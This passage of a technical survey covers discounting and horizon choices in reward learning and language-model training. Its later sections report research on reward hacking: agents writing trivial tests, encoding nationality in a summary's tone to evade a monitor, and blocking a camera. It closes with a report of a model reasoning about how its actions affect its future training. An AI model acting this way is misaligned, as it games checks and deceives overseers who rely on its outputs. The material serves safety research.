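For all three agents, they prove that in nearly every environment the behaviour cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under geometric discounting with a given γ if the agent's relative weight on a reward one step ahead differs from γ. With weights of 1/(1 + delay), that relative weight is 1/2, so the result applies to every γ except 0.5. Even at 0.5, the behaviour cannot guarantee the right policy in some environments, because the weights still differ from the second step on (1/3 against 1/4).

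The results also cover agents that count rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignore all later rewards. They do not cover average reward in general, but if all episodes have the same length, the average ranks policies in the same order as the undiscounted total, which the results do cover.

### Learning the reward and the horizon together

Xu and colleagues propose that the algorithm choose the discount factor γ along with the rewards. They argue that when demonstrations are few, the algorithm can imitate the expert better by using a γ lower than the expert's own.

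Their bound on the loss has the same form as Jiang and colleagues' bound for planning, except that here the algorithm knows the transitions and has to estimate the rewards. Lowering γ again sacrifices some long-run reward but reduces the error from limited data. They argue that the error falls partly because fewer policies can be optimal when γ is lower.

The argument about the number of policies fails under their definition. They count every policy that is optimal for some reward function with a single highest immediate reward in each state, and they state that only one policy qualifies at γ = 0. But an observer can choose any action in each state and give it a reward of 1 and all other actions 0. This reward function meets the condition and makes the chosen policy optimal at every γ, so the count does not depend on γ. The proof also shows only that some reward function that fits the data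 is close to the true one, not that the algorithm will select it. The case for a shorter horizon therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

The experiments used four kinds of task, with ten random environments of each kind. Two were grids with rewards only at a few goals. One had 100 cells and 4 goals, and the other had 225 cells and 6 goals. In the other two kinds, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. The researchers adapted two standard algorithms, one with an adjustable discount factor and one with an adjustable number of steps, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert.

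For both algorithms, the best horizon was shorter than the expert's in all four tasks and at every amount of data. With limited data, the error generally fell and then rose as the horizon lengthened. The best horizon was long when demonstrations were scarcest, dropped sharply with a few more, and then rose gradually. The researchers think a long horizon is best with very little data because it helps the algorithm work out what the expert would do in nearby states that the demonstrations leave out.

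To choose γ in practice, they tried 20 random values below 0.99, training on 80% of the demonstrations with each, and kept the value that best predicted the other 20%. This value did almost as well as the one chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than 0.99.

The error count weights harmless and disastrous differences from the expert equally, so it doesn't show how much reward the learned policies lose. The selected γ also isn't an estimate of the expert's discount factor. The expert used 0.99 in every task, and policies learned with a lower value always imitated the expert better.

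### Asking people to compare short clips

People can compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of demonstrating a task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Under this assumption, if one clip's sum is larger by d, they prefer that clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

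If each clip lasts one step, the sum is a single undiscounted reward, so the answers do not depend on γ. In the three-branch problem, a person would prefer a payment of 11 to one of 10 about 73% of the time, whatever their discount factor. With enough comparisons, an algorithm could learn every difference between payments, but those differences would not determine whether the person wants A, B or C.

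Without noise, one-step comparisons provide even less information, because they reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. The detour has the higher total reward if each step brings −4, but the lower total if each brings −6. In both cases the person prefers each step of the detour to the direct exit, so the comparisons don't determine which route is better in total.

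Even with longer clips, if both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both undiscounted sums equally and leaves the answers the same. Knox and colleagues point out that the answers therefore cannot determine this constant in episodic tasks, where it can change which behaviour is best, as it did for the robot in the maze.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. The first steps into branches B and C both give zero reward, so their summed rewards are equal. A person who judges by regret would tend to prefer the step into B if their γ is 0.9, and the step into C if it is 0.99. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to find a reward function and discount factor with the right optimal policies, even if γ is unknown at the start, though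 that discount factor may differ from the person's own.

The proof requires people to recognise good decisions. In a simulated delivery task, the regret model predicted online workers' answers better than the summed-reward model did. The task had no discounting, so the experiment did not test whether such answers can make up for an unknown γ.

### What the designer has to state

A designer who relies on inferred rewards should state the objective separately, including its deadline or discount factor and the length of a step. If the designer can offer the demonstrator choices with known rewards, such as sums of money, the demonstrator's answers can narrow down their horizon, as the choice of B did when the observer knew all the rewards.

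The designer also has to say whether the agent should adopt that horizon. Someone may pick B because their contract ends after 12 steps, while the designer wants an agent that works for years. The observer should then use the 12-step deadline to interpret the choice and the designer's own objective to train the agent. But from a choice of B under that deadline, the observer can infer only that C gives a reward of at most 11.67 per step. The designer has to supply whether C gives more than 10, which determines whether B or C is better in the long run.

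Demonstrations can also stop too early. In the earlier machine examples, an owner with a deadline of 10 steps maintains the machine nine times and then harvests. An observer who leaves after the ninth step cannot distinguish this owner from one who intends to maintain the machine forever. The designer therefore has to say whether and when the task ends, and what the machine's condition is worth at that point.

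## Horizon choices in training language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train such models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Training a language model to answer questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, is a finite-horizon problem. The state is the question plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a token to that text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of a correct answer within that limit. The state doesn't need a separate step counter, because the length of the generated text shows how many steps have passed.

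*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. With γ at 1, a correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in robotics, a correct answer would be worth about 0.135 at the start if it took 200 tokens and about 0.00004 if it took 1,000.

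A γ below 1 in the training code doesn't always mean that the objective is discounted reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that some systems use a γ slightly below 1 only when they estimate how much each token contributed to the result. This reduces noise on long texts, while the final reward still counts in full.

### Discounting to shorten the reasoning

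Long reasoning takes computing time and keeps users waiting. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a discount factor slightly below 1. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, L the average length of the correct answers, and ε = 1 − γ. A correct answer of τ tokens is worth γ to the power τ − 1, which is close to 1 − ε(τ − 1) when ε is small. The expected score is therefore about

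p · [1 − ε(L − 1)]

As ε approaches 0, the ranking of policies depends first on accuracy, and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in any finite class of policies, the Blackwell-optimal ones have the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest correct answers on average.

The approximation is off by at most ½(H−1)(H−2)ε², where H is the maximum length and ε = 1 − γ. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, γ must exceed about 0.99993 to guarantee an error below 0.01. The theorem also doesn't establish how much discounting can shorten answers, which stay long if the most accurate policy needs long reasoning.

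Ayoub and colleagues use three policies to show what happens when γ is too low. Two always succeed, in three or four steps, and the third takes only two steps but sometimes fails. With a success probability of 0.8 for the third policy, and four-step probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for the other two, the scores are:

| Policy | Chance of success | Average steps | Score at γ = 0.8 | Score at γ = 0.9 | Score at γ = 1 |
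|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.614 | **0.794** | **1** |
| 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.563 | 0.761 | **1** |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 | **0.640** | 0.720 | 0.8 |

Without discounting, policies 1 and 2 tie. Policy 1 alone is best for any γ between about 0.83 and 1, and below that range the unreliable policy 3 is best. In longer texts, γ has to be much closer to 1. If one policy is right 95% of the time using 500 tokens and another is right 90% of the time using 100, the more accurate one has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.99986.

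The average length L covers only correct answers, because a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. A small penalty per step, which Ayoub and colleagues describe as equivalent to discounting, also applies to wrong answers. Suppose two policies are each right half the time. One uses 100 tokens when right and 1,000 when wrong, and the other uses 200 when right and 100 when wrong. Discounting favours the first, while a penalty per token favours the second.

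### Which tokens count, and what training achieved

In the experiments, the score for a complete response was

γᴷ · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The final answer and the formatting did not add to K. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

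The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. If all the answers are correct and well formatted, their scores differ only because of length, and the division magnifies these differences. Given two correct answers with 100 and 200 reasoning tokens, training then favors the shorter one almost as strongly at γ = 0.9999 as at γ = 0.999. On easy questions, moving γ closer to 1 therefore barely weakens the pressure to be brief, an effect the theorem does not account for.

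Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They added a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model. They also chose γ by experiment, picking the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. These are some of the results on test problems:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted | Mean tokens, discounted |
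|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Discounting shortened responses by 13% to 43% in all twelve comparisons with an undiscounted model. Accuracy fell by at most 1.24 points, and only in three comparisons (the two OLYMPIAD rows and the MATH row above).

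The theorem doesn't predict the gains in accuracy, and some of them may be noise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there is between one and two more problems solved. The discounted models were also sometimes trained on more answers per question, because the experiments matched the total number of tokens.

On the same test, the undiscounted Phi-4 got 86% of its answers wrong, so much of the reduction in length probably came from wrong answers. The objective doesn't directly reward shortening wrong answers, but training seems to have shortened the model's answers in general.

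In a further experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy. Discounting caused little or no loss of accuracy in these tests only because the researchers checked accuracy when they chose γ.

### Discounting by token or by turn

A language model that works as an agent alternates between writing and receiving information, for example from a search engine. Each response and the result it brings make up one turn. To discount rewards, the designer must decide whether a time step is a token or a turn. Suppose a task takes ten turns of 500 tokens each. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the final reward keeps 63% of its value at the first turn. Even with γ = 0.999 per token, it keeps less than 1% at the first token.

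Discounting by token also penalises longer responses, because every extra token shrinks all the rewards that follow it. *MARFT* (2025), which trains teams of language-model agents, analyses how this distorts the value of whole actions. The remedy is to set the discount factor to 1 within a response and discount only between responses.

Several other projects measure time in turns. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments, computes the discounted sum of rewards from each turn onwards, because a single score for the whole attempt does not show which turns helped. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same and reports that choosing the right γ is crucial.

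Two projects that train models to write and then improve GPU programs chose very different discount factors (γ). In *Kevin* (2025), each attempt gets credit for its own score plus the discounted scores of later attempts. With γ = 0.4, the model improved most over eight attempts, although its first attempts were weaker than under other settings. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) allows at most three attempts and uses γ = 1. Setting γ to 0 made first attempts much worse, because they no longer earned credit for the improvements built on them. The projects differ in their models, scoring and number of attempts, so the results don't establish one best value.

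In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that discounting can reduce performance. They trained agents on AppWorld, where a typical request is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. Automatic checks determine whether the task is complete. The researchers ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the turn for any increase in the fraction passed, with a further reward for completing the task.

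Raising the per-turn discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. The agents with γ = 0.95 used fewer turns but failed more of the medium and hard tasks.

The way credit is calculated helps explain this. One part of a turn's credit is its discounted total reward minus the average of that total over all turns of all attempts at the task. Suppose two attempts succeed, one in 10 turns and the other in 40, and ignore rewards for partial progress. With γ = 0.95, the average is 0.51, but the first turn of the longer attempt is worth only 0.14. Training therefore discourages that turn even though the attempt succeeded. With γ = 1, every turn is worth 1, and neither attempt loses credit for its length.

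Ayoub and colleagues also found that discounting shortens behaviour, but they adjusted γ until it preserved accuracy. In AppWorld, the γ of 0.95 shortened attempts that needed the extra turns.

When γ is 1 for both tokens and turns, the choice of token or turn as the step doesn't change the objective, but it can still affect how well the algorithm learns. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues for estimating values turn by turn. The text grows one token at a time within a response but gains a whole block from outside between responses, which makes token-by-token estimates noisy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that token-level estimation did better in its own tests. After 400 training steps, the token-level version scored 89.8 and 66.8 on two measures, compared with 87.3 and 62.8 for the better turn-level version.

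Other methods combine turn-level and token-level credit. *VAGEN* (2025) first estimates how much each turn helped and then distributes that credit over its tokens. *VETTA* (2026) has separate discount factors for turns and tokens. It uses the turn-level estimate to set the overall credit for a response and the token-level estimate to adjust the credit within it.

The number of turns allowed in use also matters. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the advantage of trained agents over the original model can shrink or even reverse when they get fewer turns. Most of their advantage came from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and a tight limit leaves fewer turns for both. An evaluation with a generous limit can therefore overstate the benefit of training when agents are used with a tighter one.

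### A short horizon as a safeguard

A designer may also shorten the training horizon to prevent certain behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted plan that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". On each step, the agent maximises

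immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training uses γ = 0, so rewards from later steps never reinforce an earlier action. An action that sets up a later reward hack is therefore reinforced only if it looks useful to the overseer.

The formula resembles the Bellman equation, with the overseer's approval in place of the value of the next state. If the approval equals the true value under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can do better than imitation.

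Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to make reward hacking possible. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards in these two environments, but only ordinary training let the second step's reward reinforce the first step.

In the programming environment, the agent wrote ten tests and then a program, and received reward when the program passed them. A separate model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it used the same already sorted list in all ten tests and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but did better on high-quality hidden tests.

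In the loan environment, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. By design, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent exceeded this limit by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score.

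The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designer wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so the penalty for the extra steps could not exceed 0.5, which was less than the reward for the second box. An agent that looked far enough ahead would therefore get more reward by blocking the camera.

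The researchers also varied how many steps the agent optimised. Longer horizons made hacking more likely, but when approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A longer horizon does not always earn more. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original project's released data for neural-network agents on the grid, and adds a test with a learned overseer:

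| Training | Hacked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer consisted of simple models that predicted whether an action was intended behaviour or hacking. The agent trained with it did not hack, but it rarely completed the task. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that has learned so little may be unable to hack, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

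The source of the approval also matters. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed model made from the agent's summary. The agent then learned to influence that model through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. Approval has to be based on whether a plan looks good to the overseer before its results are observed, because approval based on results brings back the incentive that the short horizon removed.

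MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. The agent can still learn to make a single action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably.

MONA also limits what an agent can achieve. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that experts at first took for a mistake. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it beforehand. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered this limitation unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed MONA for more capable ones, whose hacks people might not detect.

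In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might affect its training and its behaviour beyond the current episode. A model can consider consequences beyond the end of an episode even when the training objective counts only the rewards within it.
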